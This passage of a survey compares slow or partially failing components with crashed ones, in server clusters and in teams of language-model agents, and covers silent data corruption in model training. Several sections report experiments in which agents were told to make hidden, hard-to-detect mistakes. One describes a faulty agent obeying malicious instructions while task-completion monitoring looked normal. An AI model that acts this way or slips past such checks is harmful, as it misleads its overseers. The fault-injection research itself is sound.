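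Average response times and percentiles can mislead because a system produces fewer measurements while it is slow. In one test of a replicated system, a machine was slow for 90 out of 100 seconds. Those 90 seconds produced 900 measurements, and the ten normal seconds produced 300,000. Only 0.3% of the measurements came from the slow period, so even the 99th percentile looked normal.

### Slow, crashed or removed

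This study's clearest comparison of removing a slow machine with other responses comes from HBase. Lu and colleagues delayed one machine's traffic by 100 milliseconds for two minutes and tried several responses.

| Response | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| Leave the slow machine in place | 97% |
| Shut it down | 54% |
| Restart its software | 38% |
| Adapt the time limits to recent response times | 32% |

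The slow machine has a fault tolerance of 0.03 − 0.46 = −0.43 on the measure that Milner and colleagues defined for robot swarms, so the cluster performed far better without it. The true gap may be wider, because the 54% includes the time the software took to detect the slow machine. The last row uses a detector that Lu and colleagues designed themselves.

A slightly slow machine can do less harm than a failed one. In a group of three etcd machines handling a mix of reads and writes, delaying the leader's traffic by one millisecond reduced throughput by 2%, ten milliseconds by 19%, and 100 milliseconds by 75%. Lu and colleagues estimate that a crashed follower should reduce such a group's throughput by at most a third. If losing the leader has about the same effect once the others have replaced it, the group should keep a leader that is ten milliseconds late and remove one that is 100 milliseconds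 late.

A fault severe enough to look like a crash may also do less harm than a milder one. When 10% of the etcd leader's packets were lost, enough heartbeats still arrived for it to remain leader, and it slowed the whole group. When 70% were lost, the followers elected a new leader within seconds and performance recovered. CockroachDB behaved similarly. In a cluster of ten machines that only served reads, a file-system delay of 100 milliseconds on one machine reduced throughput by 82%, while a delay of one second reduced it by 34%.

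Slow followers also reduced etcd's performance, by up to 68%, about twice the loss expected from a crashed follower. Clients stay connected to one machine as long as it answers a simple check, which a slow follower still does. The other followers had spare capacity, but the clients had no information that theirs was slow.

Time limits short enough to catch a slow machine can be too short for a busy cluster. Lu and colleagues tried 7,776 combinations of HBase settings against a delay of 100 milliseconds, and the best one cut the loss from 98% to 27%. When they kept those settings and changed the workload, the cluster failed at least once in 11 of 18 workloads. In the worst case it failed in 35 of 50 runs, so treating slowness as failure did more harm here than tolerating it.

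*Tolerating Slowdowns in Replicated State Machines using Copilots* (Ngo, Sen and Lloyd, 2020) redesigns the agreement protocol so that two leaders process every command in parallel and one can take over if the other is slow. In the paper's tests with one slow member, this was the only protocol that avoided long response times. Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison over a wider range of delays and measured throughput. Of the three protocols they tested, the new one lost the least throughput only when the delay was ten milliseconds, and a delay of 0.1 milliseconds reduced its throughput by 35%. The faster leader waits ten milliseconds before it takes over, so shorter delays slow the protocol without triggering a takeover.

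### Bugs that only a half-working machine triggers

Dong, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Detecting Fail-Slow Hardware Failure Bugs in Cloud Systems*, examined 48 failures that developers of five systems had traced to slow disks or networks. Only 6.3% showed up as poor performance. In 58.3%, a machine or one of its functions became unavailable, and 20.8% were unnoticed failures in which data became inconsistent or unreachable. A single slow device was enough to cause 89.6% of the failures.

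In one ZooKeeper failure, the leader locked a record while sending it to a new follower through a slow network card. All writes had to wait for the lock, although reads still worked. The leader's heartbeats did not need the lock, so they continued and the followers never replaced the leader. Engineers at PagerDuty spent five months finding the cause. If the card had died, the heartbeats would have stopped and the followers would have elected a new leader. The developers fixed the bug by having the leader copy the record first and send the copy without holding the lock.

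A slow machine can also get a healthy one excluded. HDFS machines pass data along a chain, and in one failure a slow disk held up the first machine. The next machine timed out, and the first then reported it as faulty. The client dropped the healthy machine and kept the slow one. In a Hadoop failure, reduce tasks with slow network cards could not fetch results from a healthy machine. They could still report the failed fetches to the job tracker, which would have been impossible if they had lost their connection completely. After enough reports, the tracker blacklisted the healthy machine.

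Dong and colleagues used these cases to build Sieve. The tool searches a program for disk and network operations that hold a lock or have a time limit, then delays one of them in each test. In 2,000 tests each of ZooKeeper, Kafka and HDFS, it found seven bugs, six of them previously unknown. In one of the Kafka bugs, a slow disk write holds a lock while the client keeps resending its request, until the repeated requests occupy every thread.

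The percentages describe serious, diagnosed bugs rather than slow hardware in general. Dong and colleagues searched for reports that mentioned terms such as "slow disk" and left out those that developers had marked as minor, so their collection would rarely include slow hardware that the software tolerated.

### What injected faults leave out

Faults in real hardware often slow only some operations. Xinda delays all of a machine's network traffic, including its heartbeats, which makes the fault easier to detect than one that doesn't delay heartbeats, so its results may understate the harm. Sieve is biased toward overstating it, because it delays a single operation, in some cases by five minutes, and its designers chose that operation as likely to cause trouble.

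Both tools inject one fault at a time. Sieve failed to reproduce 14 of the 48 known failures, including five that needed several delays in the same run. Lu and colleagues justify injecting single faults with field data in which slow machines were rare and occurred independently. That reasoning would not cover a faulty batch of network cards or a bad driver update, which could slow many machines at once.

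Most of the test clusters were also small. When Lu and colleagues repeated the etcd test with a leader delayed by 100 milliseconds, the loss fell from 75% with three machines to 51% with ten and 46% with twenty. Larger clusters are therefore not always more fragile, but as Hadoop's stall shows, even a cluster of 30 machines can stall if they all end up waiting for the same one.

The experiments also leave out the people who run a cluster. An engineer who spots a slow machine can unplug it, and Luu argues that ordinary monitoring should catch hardware this slow. In Do's Hadoop test, nobody stepped in for more than four hours, which is a long time for a cluster to stand almost idle but far less than the five months it took to explain the ZooKeeper failure.

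## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

A degraded language-model agent, unlike a slow computer, can send the other agents a fluent message that is wrong or incomplete. Researchers test the effects by corrupting prompts, messages or outputs, and some also stop agents or discard messages for comparison. In several of these tests, a missing agent does more harm than a faulty one. Most teams split a task into stages, and if one agent disappears, no other agent does its stage. If the team can notice the gap and fill it, the faulty agent can do more harm than the missing one.

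### Lost and incomplete messages

*When Messages Go Wrong*, the study of faults in agents' messages, covers more than 29,000 runs. The 100 tasks include buying from an online shop, administering a website, answering questions from a forum, fixing software bugs and doing office work. Three models worked in three kinds of team:

- In the chain, a planner instructs a worker, which gathers evidence and sends it to a verifier. The verifier passes it to a decision-maker.
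- The two-route team is the same chain, except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the decision-maker.
- In the supervised team, one supervisor gives the worker its task and judges the evidence.

In the main experiments, 15,882 runs received a fault, and 80.2% of them failed. The failure rate varied little with the kind of fault, from 73.4% for messages that timed out to 85.5% for messages with parts missing, but how often anything raised an alarm varied widely. The table covers the 8,335 failures with complete detection records.

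| Fault | Share of failures that went unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Worker's evidence arrives with parts missing | 76.2% |
| Worker's evidence arrives with its content changed | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives in place of the new one | 10.0% |
| Request to the worker never arrives | 2.3% |
| Worker's evidence never arrives | 0% |
| Worker's evidence misses its deadline | 0% |

When a message fails to arrive, the next step cannot start and the software reports an error, but an incomplete message in a valid format raises no such error.

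In one forum task, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The team's final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the task required supporting evidence. Some of the unnoticed failures are therefore correct answers without the required evidence, and a more lenient scoring rule would have counted fewer unnoticed failures.

### Why a second route helps

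The two-route team succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the supervised team. Nearly all of this advantage came from runs in which the fault occurred after the worker had finished. By then the evidence existed, and a copy could reach the decision-maker directly. When the worker never received its request, there was no evidence to send by either route, and the three teams' success rates differed by less than a percentage point.

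The second route raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points when the evidence never arrived, but by only about 42 when it arrived with its content changed. Teams with a single route nearly always failed in both cases, so a wrong message did more harm than a missing one only in teams that had a second route.

The second route barely reduced unnoticed failures. In a matched set of runs, the overall failure rate fell from 94.6% in the chain to 32.1% in the two-route team, but the share of all runs that ended in an unnoticed failure only fell from 17.6% to 16.6%. Unnoticed failures therefore made up about half of the failures that remained. A complete copy of the evidence had reached the decision-maker, but the incomplete message looked valid, so the decision-maker presumably had no reason to choose the complete one instead.

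Repeating a step can serve the same purpose as a second route. In the website administration tasks, the worker looks up information repeatedly, so it may see a lost result again. Of 110 runs in which chain and supervised teams on one model lost a tool's result, 82 received a later table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 all failed. When the same teams lost the finished evidence instead, no runs succeeded, because the lookups were already over.

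The most harmful fault depended on the task. The table shows failure rates in the two-route team.

| Task | Evidence with changed content | Evidence with parts missing |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Forum | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| Office work | 33.3% | 100% |
| Software bugs | 3.1% | 100% |

The forum, office and software tasks require explicit evidence for the final decision, so a gap in that evidence usually makes the run fail. In the shop, an agent may complete the action on the website before the fault occurs. The run can then fail because the final check relies on evidence that no longer matches what happened.

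The researchers also tried two kinds of repair on 106 failures. Resending lost requests and discarding duplicates fixed 67.9% of them, and checking the evidence and fetching it again fixed the other 32.1%. Neither method fixed a failure that the other could fix. Fetching the evidence again worked only if the fault didn't affect the new copy. In the chain, the combined repairs fixed all 18 runs in which the fault affected only the first delivery, and none of the 18 in which it also affected the repeat deliveries.

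### Terminated agents and corrupted agents

In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) stopped whole agents in MetaGPT, a team of five agents that act as product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester. The agents work largely in sequence to write a program with a graphical interface. The score is the average share of automated tests that the program passes.

In one condition, each agent had a 30% chance of being terminated, after which it sent nothing to the others. In two other conditions, each agent had a 20% chance of receiving a corrupted prompt or of having its output corrupted before the others read it. To corrupt a text, the researchers shuffled its words, deleted 60% of them or replaced 60% with random characters.

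| Team | No faults | Agents terminated | Prompts corrupted | Outputs corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 70.5% | 7.4% | 21.6% | 22.6% |
| MetaGPT with inspection | 68.1% | 4.5% | 19.3% | 47.4% |
| MetaGPT with failover | not given | 66.9% | 56.9% | 59.1% |
| MA-Mesh's own team with failover | 75.3% | 71.1% | 65.3% | 67.9% |

Without protection, terminating an agent did the most damage. If the architect is terminated, the engineer has no design to work from, whereas a garbled design is still partly usable.

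The inspection method comes from *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). An additional agent checks and corrects every message, and the other agents can challenge the messages they receive. This doubled the score when outputs were corrupt but didn't help when agents were terminated, because there were no messages from them to correct.

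Failover reversed the order of severity, making termination the mildest of the three faults. MA-Mesh attaches a small supervising program, called a proxy, to each agent, and all messages pass through the proxies. When a request arrives, the proxy forwards it to its agent and starts a timer. If the agent doesn't reply in time, the proxy replaces the agent.

If the agent does reply, other agents' proxies review the answer from the perspective of their own roles. For example, the back-end developer's proxy checks whether the architect's design lists the necessary data formats, and the front-end developer's proxy checks whether it names the parts of each page. If they find a problem, the agent gets its answer back with their comments and tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, the proxy replaces the agent.

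A dedicated agent creates the replacement and gives it a refined description of the role. The replacement receives the original inputs but none of its predecessor's work, so earlier errors do not carry over. The procedure assumes that the proxies and the dedicated agent never fail.

Dead agents never reply, so the timer caught all of them. Corrupted agents did reply, and the reviewers missed 16% of those with corrupted prompts and 18% of those with corrupted outputs. Detecting faulty agents also helped little unless they were replaced. In a web development test with all three kinds of fault at once, the full system scored 49.8%, compared with 17.6% without the reviews, 4.1% without replacement and zero without either.

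### How firm the reversal is

For MA-Mesh's own team, the gap between termination and corruption was only three to six percentage points. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the scores under corruption varied by about five points between runs, so chance could explain the gap. The same team of MetaGPT agents had a clearer gap of eight to ten points. On the other three benchmarks (web development, tool use and science questions), MA-Mesh's scores under the three faults were within four points of one another.

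The fault rate was also higher for termination (30%) than for corruption (20%), which may exaggerate how much worse termination was for the unprotected team. But the higher rate cannot explain why termination became the milder fault after failover was added.

Lee and colleagues also ran tests with a termination rate of 20%, the same as their usual corruption rate. On the graphical programs, MA-Mesh scored 66% with terminated agents, 53% to 60% with corrupted prompts and 52% to 66% with corrupted outputs. RTADev, a similar team that reviews its work but does not replace agents, did worst with terminated agents. It scored 21% with terminated agents, 30% to 37% with corrupted prompts and 40% to 55% with corrupted outputs. In web development, MA-Mesh again did better with terminated agents than with any type of corruption, but RTADev's scores showed no clear order.

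Text with most of its words deleted is easy to recognise as faulty. When an attacker altered task instructions or outputs in plausible ways, MA-Mesh's reviewers caught only 52% to 56% of the affected agents in the graphical-program tests. The score fell to about 52%, compared with 66% when the same share of agents was terminated. So the more convincing an agent's faulty output is, the more a team with failover would gain if that agent stopped.

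All the agents in the main tests, including the replacements, ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. Copies of a model often make the same errors, so replacing an agent can fix a corrupted prompt but not a mistake that the model itself tends to make.

### Taking the faulty agent's work away

Terminating an agent differs from removing it from the team, because the other agents still expect its work. None of these studies tests full removal, in which a smaller healthy team divides up the same task. *When Messages Go Wrong* and MA-Mesh compare faulty components with missing ones. This covers crashes, but the missing component's role stays unfilled. Huang and colleagues include a single agent working alone. Their healthy teams scored about five points higher than that agent on average, but one faulty member could erase the advantage or put the team below the single agent.

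Bu and colleagues come closest to comparing a degraded component with a failed one. In their four-stage arithmetic teams, the first agent extracted the numbers, and the others set up the calculation, computed the answer and formatted it. The researchers planted a wrong intermediate step and a wrong answer in the first agent's output. In one version, the later agents could also read the original problem. The researchers replaced the faulty message with either a short uninformative line or meaningless filler of the same length, which shows how the team performs without the first agent's work.

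| Model | No fault | Faulty message | Short uninformative line | Filler of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 86.7% | 60.0% | 57.5% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 57.5% | 63.3% | 60.0% |
| Phi-4 | 82.5% | 58.3% | 79.2% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 36.7% | 49.2% | 42.5% |

With Phi-4, the faulty message was clearly worse than none. Replacing it with filler brought accuracy back to the healthy level, which gives a fault tolerance of −0.29 on the measure that Milner and colleagues used for robots. With Qwen3-14B, filler did more harm than the faulty message, while the short line made no detectable difference. Neither replacement made a detectable difference with Qwen3-8B, and with Llama only the short line helped. Whether the faulty stage was better than nothing therefore varied among four small models given the same fault.

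The later stages could do without the message only because they also received the original problem. In the strict version of the team, they did not receive it, and accuracy with the fault was between 13% and 21%. Removing the faulty stage from that version would presumably have reduced accuracy to almost zero, because a blank message would have left the later stages with no numbers to work on.

Letting the later stages see the original problem raised accuracy under the fault by 23 to 39 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from showing it to the stage directly after the fault. With Qwen3-14B, that one change let the team keep 76% of its accuracy without the fault, up from 37%, and added about 60 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to the existing 918. Giving every stage the full history of earlier messages, which included the faulty message but not the original problem,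 did not help further and slightly lowered accuracy with Llama.

Bu and colleagues blanked out some or all of the problem's words to check that its content mattered and not the length of the prompt. Qwen3-14B kept 69% of its healthy accuracy when the whole problem was visible but only 22% when every word was blank, although the two prompts were nearly the same length.

For three of the four models, a single request to one model with no team gave the right answer more often than the healthy strict team did. Qwen3-14B was right 83% of the time with a single request and 57% of the time with the team.

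### Which team structures contain errors

Huang and colleagues put one faulty agent at a time into six existing systems that wrote code, solved mathematics problems, translated text and judged other models' answers. They either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made hidden mistakes, or inserted mistakes directly into its messages. Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in linear teams, where messages travel one way. It fell by 10.5% in flat teams, where agents discuss the work as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where a higher-level agent oversees the discussion.

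This result differs from that of *When Messages Go Wrong*, in which the supervised team did as badly as the chain. The supervisor there received evidence from only one worker, whereas the agent at the top of the hierarchical teams that Huang and colleagues tested could compare answers from several agents that had worked on the same thing. The important factor is whether the agent that decides has another version to compare, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

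Errors near the top of a team did more damage. In Camel, a system in which one agent gives instructions and another carries them out, the code-generation score was 25.3 with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. In MetaGPT, it was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. An agent whose job is to follow instructions has trouble recognising wrong ones.

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 types of fault in three systems and measured the share of previously solved tasks that each system could still solve. None of the faults was a crash, so the results show how well teams withstand different kinds of degradation, but not whether a missing agent would be worse.

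When the planning agent produced a plan that nobody could carry out, MetaGPT still solved as few as 44% of the tasks it could otherwise solve. For Table-Critic, in which one agent reviews answers and sends them back for correction, the figure was more than 89%. But MetaGPT wrote code and Table-Critic answered questions about tables, so part of the difference may come from the tasks rather than the systems' structure.

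Flooding agents with repeated messages did very little harm. MetaGPT still solved more than 93% of the tasks it had previously solved, because ordinary software removes duplicates before an agent sees them. Incorrectly formatted tool requests were also mostly harmless in MetaGPT and Table-Critic, since the tool returned an error and the agent tried again. Corrupting the agents' instructions did the most harm. When Jia and colleagues told MetaGPT's agents to trust one another's work without checking, the agents failed every task they had previously solved.

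How far an error travels depends on each agent it passes through. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure how strongly each agent's output changes when its input contains an error, and combine these responses along the routes between agents. As a simplified example, suppose each agent passes on a fixed share of any error it receives, half for the first agent and 80% for the second. The final answer then contains 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the original error. If the error also reaches the final agent by another route, the contributions add up.

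The full model tracks several kinds of error separately, because a false fact in the input may lead to an irrelevant answer. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effect across different teams and faults, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical model. An extra route helps when the fault comes after the routes divide, because it provides an independent copy, but it does harm when the fault comes before, because it gives the error another path.

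Language models also have some ability to reject nonsense. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that teams of language-model agents coped better with Byzantine members than teams of traditional agents did, in a range of network structures.

### Obvious faults and convincing ones

Messages with more mistakes are sometimes less harmful. Huang and colleagues found that three of their six systems did better when the share of wrong lines in a program rose from 40% to 60%, because the other agents noticed that something was wrong and asked for corrections. Syntax errors did less damage than valid code that did the wrong thing. In one example, agents spotted a bug but accepted the same code once it included a comment saying the bug had been fixed.

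Some teams even improved when the researchers inserted errors, by as much as 12% in one debate system. An obvious mistake prompted the agents to recheck their work, and they corrected an older mistake they had missed. The disruption could also help agents that were stuck repeating the same argument. A degraded component can therefore help a group if it triggers a check that the group should have made anyway.

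A fault that is harder to notice is not always more damaging. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* gave single agents faulty tools in 1,920 trials. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases when the tool returned an error and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no fault. But the only fault that clearly affected the outcome was a tool reported as missing. After that fault, 39.9% of trials ended in the same state as a healthy run, whereas two healthy runs ended in the same state 63.3% of the time.

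The missing tool would have worked if the agent had tried it again. Agents that got a wrong value had often already completed the action correctly, because the fault changed only what the tool reported. The test scored the final state of the files, bookings or accounts, so it would not count a wrong figure an agent gave the user. The test is good evidence against assuming that wrong output is always worse than no output, but it probably understates the harm wrong values can do.

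In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into the computer memory that holds the model. They flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, one of the billions of numbers that make up a model, and left the fault in place for the whole run. Their 6,814 runs include runs without faults for comparison and cover 218 tasks, such as controlling a smart home and using software tools while resisting malicious instructions.

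In the most obvious breakdown, an agent repeated a single token until it hit its output limit. This happened in 1.3% to 11.3% of faulty tool-use runs, depending on the model, and no agent recovered. The test software ended the run because the agent had taken no valid action. Agents recovered from malformed tool requests in 3% to 26% of cases. They noticed that the intended change had not happened, or compared their request with the tool's description, and then sent a corrected request.

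Output rose by 38% on average, and almost all of the increase came from these obvious breakdowns, the runs with endless repetition. In the smart-home tasks, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, while output rose by half. The repetitive runs used up computing resources that other work might have needed, much as a slow machine does in a cluster.

A few faults left the agent fluent and apparently normal but made it do the wrong thing. One agent misread a number, another changed a payment for no good reason, and a third sent a warning to the wrong person. Rubey and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They also ran the full set of tasks with a fault that had caused one agent to obey a malicious instruction. The rate of successful attacks rose from 31% to 43%, but the model completed 58% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 56% without the fault. Monitoring only task completion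 would therefore not reveal the problem.

The agents in this study worked alone, so the study shows how a faulty model behaves but not how much it would harm a team. A time limit or output limit should easily catch an agent stuck in repetition, and another agent could then take over, but neither limit would catch a fluent agent that misdirects a warning.

### Small models and stronger ones

Most of these experiments used small or older models, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. But a stronger model won't necessarily make a team more robust. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, switching between the three models rescued only 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the two-route team rescued 19% to 27%. If the only copy of the evidence is lost, even a strong model cannot read it. The model could detect that the evidence is missing and request it again, but only if the team's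 design allows that.

A more capable model helped more when the necessary information was still available. Jia and colleagues inserted false facts into the messages between MetaGPT's agents, which could still check the original request in a shared record. With GPT-5, the team still solved 45% of the tasks it had solved without the false facts, compared with 23% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 was better at spotting contradictions between the messages and the request.

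A model's ability to follow instructions closely can make a faulty instruction more harmful. After Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's agents to trust one another without checking, the system still solved 71% of the tasks it had solved before with DeepSeek-V3, but only 6% with GPT-5. Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' experiments, instructions to make hidden mistakes reduced performance by 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and by 18.2% with GPT-4o, because GPT-4o was better at making mistakes that the other agents didn't notice.

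More reasoning did not reliably improve detection either. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, models that reason at length before they answer noticed tool faults 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models that don't. The reasoning models changed their plans more often, and the two groups recovered about equally well. An instruction to check every result made no difference to detection.

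The reversal in MA-Mesh depends on corrupted agents being harder to detect than dead ones, so stronger reviewers may matter most there. When Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.4 only for the reviews and kept the small model for the working agents, the reviewers caught every agent with a corrupted prompt. The score rose from 65% to 75%, above the 71% the system scored with terminated agents and the small reviewer. The cost per task rose from $0.19 to $1.62. With reviewers this good, replacing a corrupted agent may be no harder than replacing a dead one, at least when the corruption is as crude as shuffled or missing words.

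## Studies of failures in deployed systems

Injecting a fault can show how much harm it does, but not how often it occurs in practice or how long it goes unnoticed. To find that out, researchers study deployed systems through engineers' accounts of incidents, bug reports and logs from whole fleets of machines. These sources contain many cases in which a slow, half-working or miscalculating component did serious damage for days or months. But most of these sources leave out ordinary crashes, so they are weak evidence about which kind of failure is worse overall.

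### How hardware becomes slow

Gunawi and colleagues collected 101 reports of slow hardware from five companies, four universities and three national laboratories. The incidents occurred between 2000 and 2017. Engineers had to rely on memory because there were no hardware performance logs to analyse. Gunawi and colleagues quote the operator of the cluster with the slow network card, who wrote that "the 100 node cluster began to crawl at a snail's pace".

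The slowness often began with a different kind of fault. In one case, a power supply died and its backup could not deliver enough power, so the processors ran at half speed. In another, a fan stopped, the remaining fans sped up to compensate, and their vibration slowed the disks. An engineer could classify the second incident as a complete failure or a degradation, depending on whether they blamed the fan or the disks.

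Error correction can also turn small faults into slowness. Disks occasionally fail to read a block and memory chips occasionally flip a bit, and the hardware hides these errors by trying again or repairing the data. This adds almost no delay while errors are rare. But in some of the reported incidents, networks lost or corrupted up to half their packets, and resending them cut throughput by orders of magnitude. Gunawi and colleagues recommend that hardware stop hiding errors once they become frequent, so that operators find out about them.

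About half of the slowdowns were constant, which makes them the easiest to diagnose. Others came and went, or affected only some operations. One network lost 40% of its large packets and none of its small ones. In some cases the device kept rebooting, so it alternated between working normally and not working at all.

Where the time to diagnosis is known, about half of the cases took weeks or longer. One vendor spent months failing to reproduce a slowdown at its sea-level test site because the hardware slowed down only at high altitude. Another case took months to diagnose because the slow machines were healthy. Other machines were running demanding programs and drawing so much power that too little was left for the slow ones.

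### How common slow machines are

Automatic monitoring can give a failure rate, which reports from memory cannot. *IASO* (Panda, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that the storage company Nutanix installed on 39,000 machines at its customers' sites. Each machine tracks how often its requests to the others time out. If one machine does much worse than its peers for most of a ten-minute period, the software isolates it and alerts an engineer.

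The detector found 232 confirmed cases in seven months of 2017, which gives a yearly rate of

232 × (12/7) / 39,000 = 1.02%

Panda and colleagues cite studies in which 1% to 2% of solid-state drives failed each year. Their own rate of 1.02% is per machine, and a machine has many parts, so the rate for any single part must be lower. But the 1.02% leaves out slow machines that the detector missed because they had too little work to cause timeouts, as well as 41 alerts in which the problem had disappeared by the time engineers looked.

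Before Nutanix introduced the detector, slow machines caused more than 25 complete outages at customer sites. Afterwards they caused two, both in cases that the detector missed. The paper does not give the length of the earlier period, so these numbers don't show how much the outage rate changed.

In one working cluster, a single slow machine cut storage operations from roughly 100,000 a second to almost none. About ten minutes later the software isolated the machine, and the cluster returned to its normal speed without it. The slow machine's fault tolerance was close to −1 on the measure that Milner and colleagues defined for robot swarms. The cluster had plenty of spare capacity, though, and Panda and colleagues chose this incident to illustrate their method.

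*NVMe SSD Failures in the Field* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) covers more than a million fast solid-state drives at Alibaba. During about four months of monitoring, 1.41% of the drives were abnormally slow. Failed drives were replaced at an average rate of 0.98% a year, or about 0.33% in four months, so slow drives were roughly four times as common as failed ones. Some of the slow drives may already have been slow when monitoring began, which would exaggerate the difference.

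This seems to contradict Gunawi and colleagues, who describe slow hardware as rarer than hardware that stops. But the number of slow drives found depends heavily on how they are counted. *PERSEUS* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports 304 slow drives among 248,000 at Alibaba over ten months, using a different detector. That is about 0.15% a year, a thirtieth of the rate the earlier study implies. The mix of drives may account for part of the gap, since the earlier study found slowness about six times as often in its solid-state drives as in its hard disks. Engineers also have no natural dividing line between normal and slow drives, though they rarely disagree about whether a drive has died.

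Only 0.22% of the slow drives in the 2022 study went on to stop completely, so operators cannot expect a slow drive to simply crash if they wait. They have to find and remove it, which in the 2023 study could reduce the longest delays on a machine (the slowest 0.01% of requests) by 48%.

### Why health checks miss gray failures

In a gray failure, a component passes its health checks while the programs that use it have problems. Huang, one of the researchers who introduced the term, considers "differential observability" its key feature, meaning that the health check and those programs get different evidence about the same component. A typical check tests only whether a program is running and can reply. The reply may come from a part that still works while another part is stuck.

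*Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) begins with a ZooKeeper failure much like the one that took PagerDuty's engineers five months to explain. While clients' writes were timing out, the engineer on call sent the server a standard query, "RUOK", and got the healthy reply, "IMOK". The reply was accurate only for the part of the server that answers queries, which was still working.

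The programs that depend on a component often have better evidence. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a ZooKeeper failure of this kind in which a Cassandra database had many requests time out, and ZooKeeper followers got errors when they asked the leader for data. But programs usually handle such errors by trying again, using an old copy of the data or closing the connection, without reporting the errors to the failure detector.

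Panorama, a system built by Huang and colleagues, adds code to programs so that they report the errors they encounter when using other components, as well as handling them. It then combines reports from different programs to judge whether a component has failed. When the researchers reproduced 15 real gray failures, Panorama detected each in less than seven seconds, while existing detectors found only one, after 86 seconds. Panorama can still miss a failure inside a component if no other program has encountered it yet. It can also miss a failure when requests are buffered, because a request may appear to succeed once it is in a queue, even if the component that should process it has failed.

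Lou and colleagues also examined 100 partial failures in ZooKeeper, Cassandra, HDFS, the Apache web server and the cluster manager Mesos. In 48% of them, some function was stuck while the rest of the program kept running and could still send heartbeats on time. In one case, the part of HDFS that lets programs read files directly from a local disk had stopped, and those programs hung while the rest of the server worked. Another 17% of the failures made an operation extremely slow. In 15%, the program lost data or gave wrong results without raising an alarm, as when a Mesos cleanup routine deleted data it should have kept.

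Specific production conditions, inputs or faults in other programs triggered 71% of the failures, which makes them hard to find by testing before release. In 68% of the failures, the program did not recover until someone restarted or repaired it. The median time to diagnose a failure was six days and five hours. Lou and colleagues took their cases from critical bug reports and excluded complete crashes, so the study has no comparable figure for crashes.

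One tool gives a program more realistic health checks by copying risky operations from the program's own code, such as a write to disk, and running them regularly in isolation. If the real write would hang, the test write should hang too. These checks detected 20 of 22 reproduced failures, compared with 11 for the best detector written by hand. *Orchestrating Cross Layer Anomaly Detection and Mitigation to Address Gray Failures* (2025) reports that gray failures are still a constant problem in cloud systems, partly because most detectors rely on one type of signal.

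### Processors that compute wrong answers

Unlike a stuck program, which eventually makes someone wait, a processor that calculates wrongly may cause no delay or error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

The problem became widely known in 2021. tianpan.co's *Silent data corruption meets stochastic software* (2026) recounts how Google's engineers described "mercurial cores", processor cores that occasionally give wrong results because of manufacturing defects. A core might fail only when it runs a certain instruction on certain numbers at a certain temperature. Google traced corrupted encryption keys, broken database indexes and the deletion of live data to such cores. Meta also studied its machines, and *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts the share affected at about one in 1,000. That is ten times the rate Frank and colleagues cite for Google, although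 the two companies may have counted differently.

Training a large language model exposes this kind of fault because thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) run for weeks and continually combine their results. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of them, or about six, to silent data corruption. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that numerical errors and corruption caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, in a more recent job on about 32,000 GPUs. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. Neither count includes corruption that went undetected.

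Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, looked for the rest by checking calculations during training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Much of their method rests on a property of matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work. For example,

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The rows of the result add up to 41 and 93. There is a cheaper way to get the same totals. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by those sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty GPU returns 54 where it should return 50, the second row adds up to 97 and the two totals disagree.

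Rounding also causes small disagreements, so the system repeats a suspicious calculation during an idle moment and compares the results bit by bit. Training often performs the same calculation twice to save memory, and a second method compares the two results.

In 35 million GPU-hours, these checks found 18 incidents of corruption on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three incidents caused a visible training failure. Lei and colleagues do not report how much the other 15 harmed the models, and some may have made no difference. In one job on about 10,000 GPUs, however, corruption made the model's error jump sharply. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) also found that a fault on a single GPU can seriously disrupt training.

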